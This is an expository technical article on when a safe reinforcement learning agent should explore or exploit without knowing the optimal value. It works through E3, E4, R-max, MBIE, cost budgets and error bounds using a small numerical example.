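# When to explore and when to exploit in safe reinforcement learning if the optimal value is unknown

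## The choice between exploring and exploiting, and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. After each action, the environment changes and returns a number called the reward. The agent is never shown the right action, so it has to learn from experience, over many steps, which ways of acting yield the most reward.

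An agent that is still learning can exploit, which means following the best course of action it has found so far, or explore, which means trying something whose effects it does not yet know. Exploring usually lowers reward now but may raise it later. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) describe how an agent that explores too little may never arrive at the best behaviour, while one that explores too much takes far too long to get close to the best reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do, which makes the choice harder because an untried action may cause harm, such as breaking a robot.

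Most learning methods never make an explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) observed in *When should agents explore?* that virtually all of them used a single way of behaving that changed only gradually, with some exploration mixed in throughout. Kearns and Singh's Explicit Explore or Exploit algorithm (E3) is an exception. It computes one plan for exploring and another for exploiting, then picks between them. In *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, Bossens and Bishop (2021) extended it to problems with safety limits. An algorithm that switches outright needs a test for when to switch, but the agent cannot run the obvious test because it requires the optimal value, which is unknown.

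### States, actions and value

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and the rewards the agent collects. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent does not know the probabilities or the rewards at the start.

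Kearns and Singh also assume that the states are few enough to treat one by one and that the agent can always tell which state it is in, though they admit the latter may be impractical for some problems. They further assume that rewards are never negative and that their average in any state stays below a fixed maximum. The maximum matters because without one a single unvisited state could be worth any amount. Bossens and Bishop point out that designers can often supply such a maximum from the problem itself, for instance when the reward stands for a limited resource such as energy or money.

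A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value, from a given state, is the expected sum of the future rewards the agent collects by following it, with later rewards counting for less:

value = average of (first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets an upper limit on the value of any policy. This limit, the value ceiling G, is the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the value an agent would have if it collected the maximum reward at every step for ever.

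The optimal value, V*, is the highest value that any permitted policy can reach from a given state, where safety limits may restrict which policies are permitted. Under discounting, an agent cannot make up later for poor rewards early on, so Kearns and Singh guarantee only that it will end up with a near-optimal policy for the state it is then in. This guarantee is weak because even an agent that has wrecked itself and can never earn reward again can satisfy it. V* from that state is zero, so every policy is optimal. Near-optimal value is therefore no evidence of safety, which needs a separate condition.

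### A small example

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the maximum reward is 1, so G = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent is in a start state where the reward is 0, and it has two actions.

The first, Work, always leads to a familiar state that gives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever. The value of that state is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Reaching it from the start state takes one step with no reward, so the value of Work is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

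The second, Side door, leads to the same familiar state with probability 0.97. With probability 0.03 it leads to a state that the agent has not learned about. Write U for the optimal value from that unknown state. All the agent can say about U is that it lies between 0 and the ceiling of 10. If the agent acts as well as possible after going through the door, then

value of Side door = 0.9 × (0.97 × 6 + 0.03 × U) = 5.238 + 0.027 × U

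| Value of the unknown state (U) | Value of Work | Value of Side door | Optimal value (V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.238 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.508 | 5.508 |

V* is the larger of the values in the two middle columns, so it lies between 5.4 and 5.508. Choosing the door over Work can raise expected reward by at most 0.108 or lower it by at most 0.162. Neither figure includes any damage that opening the door may cause.

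### Tolerance, failure probability and sample complexity

An agent required to find the exact optimum would explore for a very long time, so theorists require only a nearly optimal policy. The tolerance, ε, is how far a policy's value may fall below V* and still count as nearly optimal. Because ε is an amount of value, how strict it is depends on G. In the example, ε = 0.05 is fairly strict, while every policy would pass at ε = 10.

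The tolerance also fixes how far ahead the agent has to look. Rewards in the distant future count for so little that beyond some number of steps they cannot add up to more than ε. Kearns and Singh show that

(1 / (1 − γ)) × ln(maximum reward / (ε × (1 − γ)))

steps are enough. With the example's numbers and ε = 0.05 that comes to 10 × ln 200, or about 53 steps. This is why their algorithm, and Bossens and Bishop's after it, can plan in stretches of fixed length even though the agent's life has no end.

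An agent learns from samples, which can be misleading. A hundred trips through the side door might all happen to end in the familiar state, and the agent would then mistake the door for a second way to work. Even a careful agent can't rule this out entirely, so each guarantee comes with a failure probability δ, chosen in advance, which is the chance that the guarantee does not hold. In *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, Russel (2019) explains that ε describes the quality of the solution and δ the confidence in it. Researchers call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", where δ accounts for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately".

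An algorithm's sample complexity is defined in some papers as the number of steps it needs before its guarantee holds, and in others as the number of steps on which it falls more than ε short of optimal. Before Kearns and Singh, results for general Markov decision processes gave no such figure. For example, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the optimal values provided that the agent visits every state infinitely often. This result doesn't specify how to arrange the visits or how good the agent will be after a million steps. Kearns and Singh proved a bound that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states, 1/(1 − γ) and the maximum reward. Because the bound is polynomial, halving the tolerance ε multiplies it by roughly a constant factor, though that factor can be large.

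The letter ε has a second use in this field, unrelated to tolerance. In "ε-greedy" exploration, as Russel describes it, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best, so ε = 0.05 means that one step in twenty is random. The method makes no comparison with V*, and the agent keeps taking inferior actions as long as ε stays above zero. Designers can shrink ε over time, but Russel notes that a sensible rate is hard to set because the schedule does not respond to what the agent has learned. The method has a defect where safety matters, because the random action is as likely to be a dangerous one as any other. From here on, ε always means the tolerance.

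### A cost budget, and states the agent must never enter

One way to include safety in the problem is to use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which gives every step a cost as well as a reward and sets a budget, d. A policy is permitted if its expected total cost, discounted like the rewards, is at most d. V*, the standard for the agent's performance, is then the best value among the permitted policies only, so a tighter budget can lower it. Costs are kept separate from rewards because, if the designer simply subtracted them, a large enough reward could outweigh any amount of harm.

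*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative limit with an electric car that may use no more energy on the way to the next charging station than its battery holds. A limit on the *expected* total is weaker, because a driver who stays within the battery's capacity on average will still run out of charge on some trips. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that keeps the expected cost of every policy it runs within the budget, but they state that this does not guarantee that every run stays within it.

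Their failure probability is the chance that misleading samples cause the agent to choose a policy whose expected cost is over budget. It doesn't account for individual runs that cost more than d, which can happen even when learning goes perfectly.

Suppose that entering the unknown state causes damage with a one-time cost of 1. The expected discounted cost of choosing the side door is then 0.9 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.027. A budget of d = 0.05 permits this choice, although about one passage in 33 causes the damage.

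That is acceptable for some applications but not for others. The second meaning of safety is that the agent never enters a dangerous state. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the strict form, which requires a condition on the state to hold at every future time step and under every policy the agent uses while learning, not only the final one. Safety in this sense requires the agent to leave the side door shut unless it can show that the unknown state is harmless, whatever the size of d.

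Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Several limit an expected amount, which the survey calls "averaged" safety. Others require the limit to hold with probability 1. These usually achieve more safety but less reward, and Wachi and colleagues say the choice depends on the application.

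*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to set costs so that a budget also limits the chance of ever entering a dangerous state. Suppose a run lasts n steps and the designer wants that chance to be at most p. Each step in a dangerous state costs 1 − p/n, and each step in a safe state costs −p/n, so the total cost is the number of dangerous steps minus p. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of dangerous steps is at most p. The chance of at least one dangerous step is no greater than the expected number of them, so it is also at most p. The argument is exact without discounting, and for a run of fixed length the error from discounting shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

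The converse does not hold, because a policy can meet a limit on the chance of danger and still exceed a budget of the same size on the expected number of dangerous steps. Suppose a policy enters danger in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for twenty steps. Its chance of danger is 0.01, which is below a limit of 0.05, but its expected number of dangerous steps is 0.2, which exceeds a budget of 0.05. A budget can therefore stand in for a limit on the chance of danger, but it rules out some policies that meet the limit. The two are equivalent when the limit is zero, since an expected count of zero dangerous steps means that there is no chance of one.

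Either kind of safety can apply during learning or only afterward, but only safety during learning is of much use for a question about exploration. Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms for CMDPs satisfy the constraint only at convergence and may violate it before then. They add that without some prior assumption about how the environment behaves, the agent cannot certify that any policy is safe during learning, including its first one.

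### The ideal rule

With these terms the test for switching takes one line:

**Exploit if the estimated value of the current best policy is at least V* − ε. Otherwise explore.**

The line appears almost word for word in the pseudocode of Bossens and Bishop's E4 algorithm, where they mark it "Idealised (π* is unknown)", with π* standing for the optimal policy. Similarly, Kearns and Singh first prove their main theorem about E3 for a version that receives the optimal value V* as an input, and later replace the comparison with a test on the chance of reaching unknown states.

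The agent can estimate the value of its current policy if that policy keeps to familiar states, because it has data on them. V* is harder to estimate because it depends on every permitted policy, including those that pass through states the agent has hardly visited. In the example, the agent knows that Work is worth 5.4. With ε = 0.05, it should exploit if V* is at most 5.45, which holds when U, the value of the unknown state, is at most about 7.85. The agent should therefore exploit if U is 5, but explore if U is 9, because V* is then 5.481, which is 0.081 more than Work is worth.

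To find out which of these holds, the agent would have to go through the side door, probably many times, since only three passages in a hundred lead anywhere new, and then try the actions it finds on the other side. The rule is meant to limit such exploration, but the agent can apply it only after doing the exploration it might have ruled out. Where safety is at stake, this can do harm as well as waste time, because the agent may learn that U is low only by falling into a pit, too late for the rule to prevent the fall.

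An agent can know V* without knowing the optimal policy. In uncommon cases, a designer knows the best achievable score from another source but not how to achieve it, and an agent given that number can run the rule as written. Even without the exact value, the agent can apply the rule at ε = 0.05 if it knows whether V* is above or below 5.45, but its observations so far don't determine this.

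## Testing the choice on the part of the environment already known

The ideal rule needs V*, which the agent does not have. E3 instead uses the probability of leaving the known part of the environment, which the agent can compute from its own data. If the agent could hardly ever leave, the unknown part can add little to its value, so its best policy within the known part must be close to optimal. If it could leave fairly easily, it does so and learns something new. Kearns and Singh first presented E3 at a conference in 1998 and published a fuller journal version in 2002.

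### Balanced wandering and known states

At the start, every state is unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and breaks ties at random, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. It records each reward and next state. From these records it computes the average reward in the state and, for every action, the share of tries that led to each next state.

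A state becomes known once the agent has visited it a fixed number of times, m, during balanced wandering, in which the agent tries every action in a state about equally often. The designer sets m high enough for the estimates to be accurate with high probability, so a smaller error tolerance requires a larger m. The agent never wanders in a known state again.

This limits how long the agent can wander in total. With N states, an agent that has wandered for N × (m − 1) + 1 steps must have visited at least one of them m times. For three states and m = 1,000, that is 2,998 steps. The agent can't wander for more than N × m steps in total, since every state would then be known. The remaining problem is getting from the known states to the unknown ones quickly enough, and most of the algorithm deals with this.

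Using the same m everywhere wastes tries, because some actions have more predictable effects than others and need fewer. Domingo's *Faster Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (1999) replaced the fixed count with adaptive sampling, which adjusts the number of tries to the data, and obtained a significantly smaller worst-case bound. Guo and Brunskill's PAC-EXPLORE algorithm (2015) marks individual state-action pairs as known. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as very similar to E3 in operation, with confidence bounds that are more efficient in practice.

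Balanced wandering, in which the agent always takes the least-tried action, does not account for harm. If the agent stays in a state long enough, it will try the one action that breaks the robot, whereas an agent that acts at random may never choose it.

### The known-state model

The agent uses its records to build a model that covers only the known states. A step from one known state to another keeps its estimated probability. Every other step leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

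The known-state model is pessimistic because it assigns zero reward outside the known states, and rewards are never negative. A policy receives the same reward in the model as in the environment while it stays in the known states, and at least as much in the environment after it leaves. In the example, Side door has a value of 0.9 × 0.97 × 6 = 5.238 in the known-state model, the same as in the environment when U = 0.

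This comparison assumes an exact known-state model, meaning one that contains the true probabilities. The agent has only an estimate of this model, and Kearns and Singh's Simulation Lemma relates the two. If every transition probability and average reward in a model is close enough to its true value, then every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in the environment. The lemma has to cover every policy because the agent will search the model for the best one, and the search tends to pick a policy whose value is higher in the model than in the environment.

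The proof deals with rare transitions separately. The estimate for a transition that happens once in a million tries can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the agent is unlikely to make such a transition within the planning horizon of T steps, so the error hardly affects the value. For more common transitions, a small absolute error is also a small relative error, and small relative errors compound only mildly over T steps. Balancing these two effects gives a required accuracy of the order of (ε / (N × T × G))².

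That is a very strict requirement. Working through the proof with three states, T = 53, G = 10 and ε = 0.05, each estimated probability has to lie within about 7 × 10⁻¹² of the truth. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to get good constants, and later versions of the lemma ask for much less. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the form that is now standard:

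error in value ≤ e_r / (1 − γ) + γ × e_p × (maximum reward) / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

Here e_r is the largest error in any average reward, and e_p is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities for any one action in one state. At γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 10 × e_r + 45 × e_p. If the rewards are exact, an e_p of about 0.001 keeps the error in value below 0.05.

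*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that even this bound is too pessimistic for a crude model. The usual proof assumes that the model can misplace more probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and estimated distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e_p/2 of the overlap remains after each step, so it never falls below zero. They also show that their bound cannot be improved, by constructing two environments whose values differ by exactly that much. With e_p = 0.3 and exact rewards, the standard bound in the example is 13.5, which is useless because no value exceeds 10, while theirs is about 5.7. At e_p = 0.001 both are about 0.045. The refinement therefore matters for rough models but makes almost no difference at the accuracy E3 requires before it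 treats a state as known.

### Two plans from one model

Whenever the agent is in a known state, it makes two plans from the estimated model. It plans offline, without taking any steps in the environment, so the planning itself can do no harm.

The first plan is the exploitation policy, the one with the highest value in the model over the next T steps. To find it by value iteration, the agent works out the best action in each state when one step remains, then uses those results to find the best action when two steps remain, and so on up to T. The number of calculations is proportional to N² × T.

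To find the exploration policy, the agent repeats the calculation with the same transitions but different rewards. It ignores the environment's rewards and assigns a reward only to the end state, which represents everything unknown. If that reward is 1 on arrival and 0 afterwards, and later rewards are not discounted, the highest value in this altered model equals the escape probability, the largest chance of leaving the known states within T steps.

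Kearns and Singh's printed version instead gives the maximum reward for every step in the end state, so the calculation maximises the expected time spent outside the known part of the environment. A policy with a small chance of leaving at once can then beat a policy with a large chance of leaving late. The selected policy may therefore be less likely to escape than the best one, by a factor of up to about T. This loss doesn't invalidate a polynomial guarantee, but giving the reward only once, on arrival, avoids it.

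The exploration policy's main advantage over occasional random actions is that it is a plan of many steps. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes a chain of states in which one action leads to the next state and every other action leads back to the beginning. The only reward is at the far end. With two actions and a chain of 20 steps, an agent that acts at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts. An agent running E3 learns the first few states by wandering, then goes straight through them to the first state it does not know.

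### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

The agent now has a best plan for staying and a best plan for leaving. Kearns and Singh's central result is that at least one of them is good. To state it, write V*_T for the highest value any policy can reach in the real environment when only the first T rewards count, and let α be any small amount of value. From any known state, at least one of these holds:

- some policy has a T-step value in the exact known-state model of at least V*_T − α;
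- some policy leaves the known states within T steps with probability greater than α / G.

The proof takes a few lines. Take a policy that achieves V*_T in the real environment and list every path of T steps it might follow. Some of these paths stay in the known states throughout, and the others leave at some point. Each path contributes its probability times the discounted rewards along it, so

V*_T = contribution of the paths that stay + contribution of the paths that leave

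Let K be the same policy's T-step value in the exact known-state model. Paths that stay in the known states have the same probabilities and rewards in the model as in the environment, so K includes their whole contribution. Paths that leave may also add rewards collected before leaving, and they cannot lower K because no reward is negative. The paths that stay therefore contribute at most K.

If K is at least V*_T − α, this policy satisfies the first alternative and there is nothing more to prove. If K is smaller than that, the paths that stay contribute less than V*_T − α, so the paths that leave must contribute more than α. No single path can earn more than the ceiling G. The contribution of the paths that leave is therefore at most G times their total probability, and

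probability of leaving > α / G

which is the second alternative.

For the discounted case, Kearns and Singh use a cruder ceiling, T times the maximum reward, which would be 53 in the example. The argument also holds with G = 10, the form of ceiling that Bossens and Bishop use, and this makes the result about five times stronger.

In the example with U = 10, Work is the best policy in the known-state model, but its value is 0.108 below that of using the side door. This gap exceeds α = 0.1, so the lemma's first alternative fails and some policy must escape the known states with probability above 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. Using the side door does so with probability 0.03.

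The true figure is three times the guaranteed one because the proof includes all the reward from paths that leave the familiar state, up to the ceiling, without subtracting the 6 that the agent would have received by staying. Both alternatives can also hold at once, so an available escape is not evidence that escaping would increase the agent's reward.

### The test with V*, and the test without it

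In the version that receives V*, the agent wanders whenever it is in an unknown state. In a known state, it makes its two plans and compares the estimated value of the exploitation policy with V* − ε/2. If the estimate is at least that high, the agent halts and returns the exploitation policy. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for up to T steps and goes back to wandering as soon as it enters an unknown state. If it doesn't enter one within T steps, it tries again.

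The agent cannot explore indefinitely. Each attempt at exploration has some minimum chance of escaping, and each escape produces at least one step of wandering. Since the agent can wander for at most N × m steps, the number of attempts is also limited, with high probability. In the worst case, the agent comes to know every state. Escape is then impossible, so only the lemma's first alternative remains, and the exploitation policy must be good. Often the agent can halt much earlier, with large parts of the environment still unknown.

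Section 6 of Kearns and Singh's paper removes V*. The algorithm used it only to decide between the two plans, and the lemma allows the agent to decide from the other side. Read in reverse, it means that if no policy escapes with probability above α / G, then some policy in the known-state model is within α of optimal. The escape probability depends only on transitions out of known states, which the agent has measured. The test becomes:

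**Explore while the escape probability exceeds ε / (2G). Otherwise exploit.**

E3 uses this test instead of a comparison with V*. The only assumption it needs about the unknown states is that none is worth more than G. Bossens and Bishop's E4 adds a third plan, for returning to the known states.

Kearns and Singh write that without V* it is "safe to have a bias towards exploration". Here "safe" means only that an agent that explores more than it needs to is still guaranteed to end up with a near-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. The agent may damage itself or its surroundings on the way, and E3 contains nothing to prevent this.

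The bias is also strong. Kearns and Singh concede that an agent using this test explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits at all. For an agent in a building, that would include any stairwell it can reach with a probability above the threshold, however well it already does its job on the ground floor. They also concede that their bounds are far too large to claim immediate practical relevance, though they expected the underlying ideas to lead to a competitive algorithm. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) similarly complains that theorists have sought near-optimal policies within times that are polynomial but long, while practitioners need satisfactory policies and still mostly use heuristics.

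### Exploring on a schedule

As a more practical alternative, Kearns and Singh suggest choosing between the plans at random. When the agent reaches a known state after t steps in total, it follows the exploration policy with probability α(t) and the exploitation policy otherwise. (This α(t) is unrelated to the α in the lemma.) With their example, α(t) = 1/t, the agent exploits most of the time and may earn much more while learning than an agent that explores everything first.

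They add that standard analyses guarantee the agent will still reach a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. They give no proof, and the claim looks doubtful for the 1/t schedule. Even if the agent could start an exploration at every step, the expected number of explorations in n steps would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, only slightly more than the natural logarithm of n. For a million steps, that is about 14. Reaching an expected total of 100 would take more than 10⁴³ steps.

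The exploitation policy may leave the known states by accident and provide extra data. In an environment where it never does, the agent has to rely on the scheduled explorations, and the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of explorations required. A schedule that falls more slowly, such as α(t) = 1/√t, would avoid this. The expected number of explorations would then grow in proportion to √n, which is fast enough for a polynomial bound.

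Lecture notes from the Technion on ε-greedy exploration use a similar rate, with the chance of a random action equal to a constant divided by the number of earlier visits to the current state. The expected number of random actions in a state then grows logarithmically with the number of visits. That is enough for convergence in the limit, which is the aim there, because a logarithm eventually exceeds any number, but it is a poor basis for guaranteeing how long learning will take.

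The schedule spreads the exploratory attempts over a longer time, but each attempt is as risky as before.

### Dividing the tolerance among the errors

The argument so far has treated the agent's estimates as exact, but they contain errors that the printed constants do not fully allow for. The problem arises in the version that receives V*, when the agent decides to explore. Kearns and Singh state that whenever the exploitation policy fails the comparison with V* − ε/2, the exploration policy escapes with probability at least ε / (2G). The lemma with α = ε/2 does not directly give this bound, because it concerns values in the exact known-state model over T steps, while the agent's comparison uses estimated values and the full V*.

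Suppose that the estimated value of every policy is within ε/8 of its value in the exact model, and that rewards after step T are worth at most ε/8. If the exploitation policy fails the test:

1. The highest estimated value is below V* − ε/2.
2. The highest value in the exact known-state model is therefore below V* − ε/2 + ε/8 = V* − 3ε/8.
3. Leaving out rewards after step T lowers the optimum by at most ε/8, so V*_T is at least V* − ε/8.
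4. Every policy in the exact known-state model therefore falls short of V*_T by more than 3ε/8 − ε/8 = ε/4.

The lemma now applies with α = ε/4, and the guaranteed escape probability is ε / (4G), half the printed figure.

Larger model errors reduce the guaranteed chance of escape even further. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* presents E3 with costs in place of rewards and combines the ε/2 test with a model error of up to ε/2. When the agent exploits, the two halves add up to ε, as intended. When it explores, the model error can account for the entire apparent shortfall, and the lemma then no longer guarantees any chance of escape. The same notes run the exploration policy for 1 / (1 − γ) steps, or ten steps in the example. Rewards after the tenth step can still be worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5, far more than any tolerance of interest. To keep the horizon error to ε/8 with ε = 0.05,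 the agent has to look about 74 steps ahead.

The agent also computes its exploration policy from estimates, so that policy may be slightly less likely to escape than the best one. If every estimated escape probability is within ε / (32G) of the true value, the difference is at most ε / (16G), and the agent still escapes with probability above 3ε / (16G).

The bound remains polynomial because these changes increase it by factors that are the same for every ε and every environment, apart from the effect of a slightly longer horizon. Halving the guaranteed escape probability roughly doubles the number of attempts the agent may need. Cutting the permitted model error to an eighth has a larger effect. In Kearns and Singh's formula, the number of visits to each state is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the permitted error, so the visits increase by a factor of 8⁴ = 4,096.

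A lower threshold would recover some of the loss. With errors of ε/8, an agent that exploits under the printed test is at most 5ε/8 short of optimal, so 3ε/8 of the tolerance goes unused. If the designer lowers the threshold to V* − 7ε/8, an exploiting agent is at most ε short, and the guaranteed escape probability rises to 5ε / (8G).

The test without V* does better because the agent measures the escape probability directly. Suppose the agent exploits when its estimate of that probability is at most the printed threshold of ε / (2G), and that the estimate is within ε / (8G) of the truth. The tolerance then divides as follows.

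| Source of the shortfall | Largest loss of value |
|---|---|
| Escapes that the agent judges too unlikely to pursue | ε/2 |
| Error in the estimated escape probability | ε/8 |
| Error in the estimated values | ε/4 |
| Rewards after step T | ε/8 |
| Total | ε |

The error in estimated values counts twice because the model may understate the best policy's value by ε/8 and overstate the chosen policy's value by another ε/8. Lobel and Parr derive the same doubling for any policy chosen from an approximate model. The total is exactly ε, so the printed threshold still holds in this version. When the agent explores, its real chance of escape is above ε / (2G) − ε / (8G) = 3ε / (8G).

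Kearns and Singh also divide the failure probability δ into three equal parts. The first covers the chance that some known state has bad estimates, and the second covers the chance that repeated explorations produce too few escapes. The third covers bad luck while exploiting, which matters only when the agent's goal is a high average reward without discounting. Because the estimates for all N states may have to be accurate at once, each state gets a failure probability of δ / (3N).

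### The test in the small example

In the example, the agent knows its familiar options exactly, so there is no estimation error, and the values already include all future rewards. The whole tolerance is therefore available for the lemma, and the threshold is ε / G, or ε / 10. The agent can leave the known states only through the side door, so the escape probability from the start state is 0.03.

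| Tolerance (ε) | Threshold (ε / G) | Escape probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Exploit |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Explore |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Explore |

The choice changes at ε = 0.3. An agent that had to allow for errors and used the printed threshold of ε / (2G) would explore at any tolerance below 0.6, including 0.5. Uncertainty about the known states thus makes the agent explore unknown ones more often. If the unknown state is dangerous, collecting more data about the known states can reduce the risk.

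At ε = 0.1, exploring is reasonable, because if U is 10, Work is 0.108 short of optimal, just outside the tolerance. At ε = 0.2, exploring cannot be necessary, because Work is never more than 0.108 short, whatever the value of U. The agent still opens the door, and if the state behind it causes damage, the agent runs a 3 per cent chance of that damage for a gain that is within the tolerance.

In the other 97 per cent of cases, the agent arrives in the familiar state, which gives a reward of 0.6 forever. That state has no exit, so the escape probability there is zero. The agent halts with a policy that is optimal for that state. This satisfies the guarantee, but the agent has learned nothing about where else the door can lead.

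The agent explores unnecessarily at ε = 0.2 because the test compares the chance of leaving with a fixed threshold, regardless of how much reward the agent already gets. Suppose the familiar state gave the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Work would then be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and no policy from the start state can be worth more than that. The agent could be certain that Work was optimal without opening the door. But the escape probability would still be 0.03, and at ε = 0.2 the test would still send the agent through the door.

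## Bounding the optimal value from above

The escape-probability test gets by without V*. The agent can also enclose V* between two numbers that it is able to calculate. The upper number, U, is the value the best policy would have if everything uncertain turned out as well as the data allow. (In the first example U stood for the value of the unknown state. From here on it means this upper bound.) The lower number, L, is the value the agent's current policy would have if everything uncertain turned out badly. The test is then:

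**Exploit if U − L is at most ε. Otherwise explore.**

The proof takes two lines:

1. V* is at most U, and the value of the current policy is at least L.
2. The current policy therefore falls short of V* by at most U − L, which is at most ε.

Both bounds must hold every time the agent runs the test. If each check carried a fresh 5 per cent risk of error, the agent would eventually stop on a misleading bound, so designers make the bounds wide enough that all of them hold at once with probability 1 − δ. Even when the bounds hold, a gap above ε doesn't show that the current policy is bad, since the policy may be optimal while the agent lacks the data to prove it.

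If the agent knows its familiar options exactly, it can compute both bounds from the known-state model by changing only the value of the end state, which represents everything unknown. It sets that value to zero for L and to the ceiling G for U.

### The gap in the small example

With the unknown state at the ceiling of 10, Side door is the better choice, so U = 5.508. The agent's current best policy is Work, which involves nothing unknown, so L = 5.4. The gap is 0.108.

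| Tolerance (ε) | Gap test (U − L = 0.108) | Escape-probability test (threshold ε / G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exploit | Exploit |
| 0.2 | Exploit | Explore |
| 0.1 | Explore | Explore |

The tests disagree at ε = 0.2 because the escape-probability test counts every escape as a gain of the full ceiling, for a total of 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. Discounting the step to the unknown state lowers this to 0.27, and subtracting the value of the familiar state, 0.9 × 0.03 × 6 = 0.162, leaves 0.108, which is below ε.

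When the familiar state already gives the maximum reward, the gap test also prevents the pointless exploration that occurs under the other test. U and L are then equal, so the agent leaves the door shut at any tolerance.

With exact estimates, and leaving aside rewards beyond the planning horizon, the gap test never explores where the other test exploits. Take the policy that achieves U, which is the optimistic policy. Raising the end state from zero to G changes its value only on paths that leave the known states, and by at most G on each. L is at least this policy's value with the end state at zero, because the exploitation policy is the best one in that model. So

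U − L ≤ G × (probability that the optimistic policy leaves the known states)

and a small escape probability forces a small gap. The inequality is also useful in the other direction. If the gap exceeds ε, the optimistic policy leaves with probability above ε / G, so an agent that explores by following it collects new data at the rate that E3's guarantee requires.

### R-max: one policy for both purposes

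Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, went further and dropped the choice between two plans. Their agent always follows the optimistic policy. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with a model that contains the N real states and one fictitious state. Every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to the fictitious state, which gives the maximum reward for ever.
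2. The agent computes the best policy in this model for the next T steps. It follows the policy for T steps, or until it has tried some action often enough to count that action as known in that state.
3. It notes the reward of each action the first time it tries it, and the next state every time.
4. When an action becomes known in a state, the agent replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies and plans again.

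The agent assumes an unknown action has the highest possible value, so it heads for one whenever it can get there without giving up too much reward. Otherwise, the same calculation keeps the agent to actions it already knows.

Brafman and Tennenholtz call the supporting result the implicit explore or exploit lemma, and it has nearly the same form as Kearns and Singh's. For any small amount α, the optimistic policy either earns within α of the optimum or reaches an unknown action within T steps with probability at least α divided by the maximum reward. The divisor is the maximum reward because they measure average reward per step, without discounting. The proof compares the policy's reward in the model with its reward in the environment. The two can differ only on paths that reach an unknown action, and the reward in the model is never below the optimum. If such paths are rare, the reward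 in the environment must therefore be close to the optimum.

From this they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected average reward comes within 2ε of the best available after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. As with E3, the constants are enormous. Unless δ is extremely small, an action becomes known after about (4 × N × T × maximum reward / ε)³ tries. With three states, T = 53 and a tolerance of 0.05 in average reward, each action needs two trillion tries.

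R-max avoids an explicit choice between exploring and exploiting because it also covers games against an adversary, who may be able to keep the agent away from anything new. The agent can't simply decide to explore in such a game, since the outcome also depends on what the adversary does. Following the optimistic policy ensures that the agent either learns something or earns enough reward.

But this simplicity makes the agent explore even when it is very unlikely to reach anything unknown. If the chance of reaching the unknown state through the side door is p, the door is worth 5.4 + 3.6 × p in the optimistic model. That is more than Work for every p above zero, so an agent running R-max opens the door even if p is one in a million. This holds at every tolerance, because the tolerance only affects how many tries make an action known. Brafman and Tennenholtz remark that in an ordinary Markov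 decision process the agent could probably recognise at some point that its model is good enough, by bounding the chance of reaching unknown states. The gap test is sharper because it also accounts for what the agent already earns.

They acknowledge that an agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action in the first state, even when every other action leads somewhere bad with no way back. They therefore regard their results as mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other. A robot that can break doesn't meet this condition.

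### Shrinking the bonus with each visit

In R-max an action keeps its maximum value through all the tries that make it known, then drops to its estimate in one step. Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation (MBIE) lowers it a little after each try. In the simpler of its two versions, the agent plans with

optimistic value of an action = average reward so far + β / √n + γ × (average optimistic value of the next state)

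where n is the number of tries so far and β is a constant that the designer chooses according to ε and δ. The middle term is the bonus. It halves each time n quadruples, at the same rate as the error in an average.

Suppose the bonus is 10 / √n and the agent tries an action worth 3 without the bonus, while Work is worth 5.4. If the averages are accurate, the action stops looking better than Work once 10 / √n falls below 2.4, which takes 18 tries. With a fixed threshold of m = 1,000, the agent might try the action all 1,000 times. When each try carries some risk, stopping earlier reduces the total risk, but it doesn't make the first try any safer.

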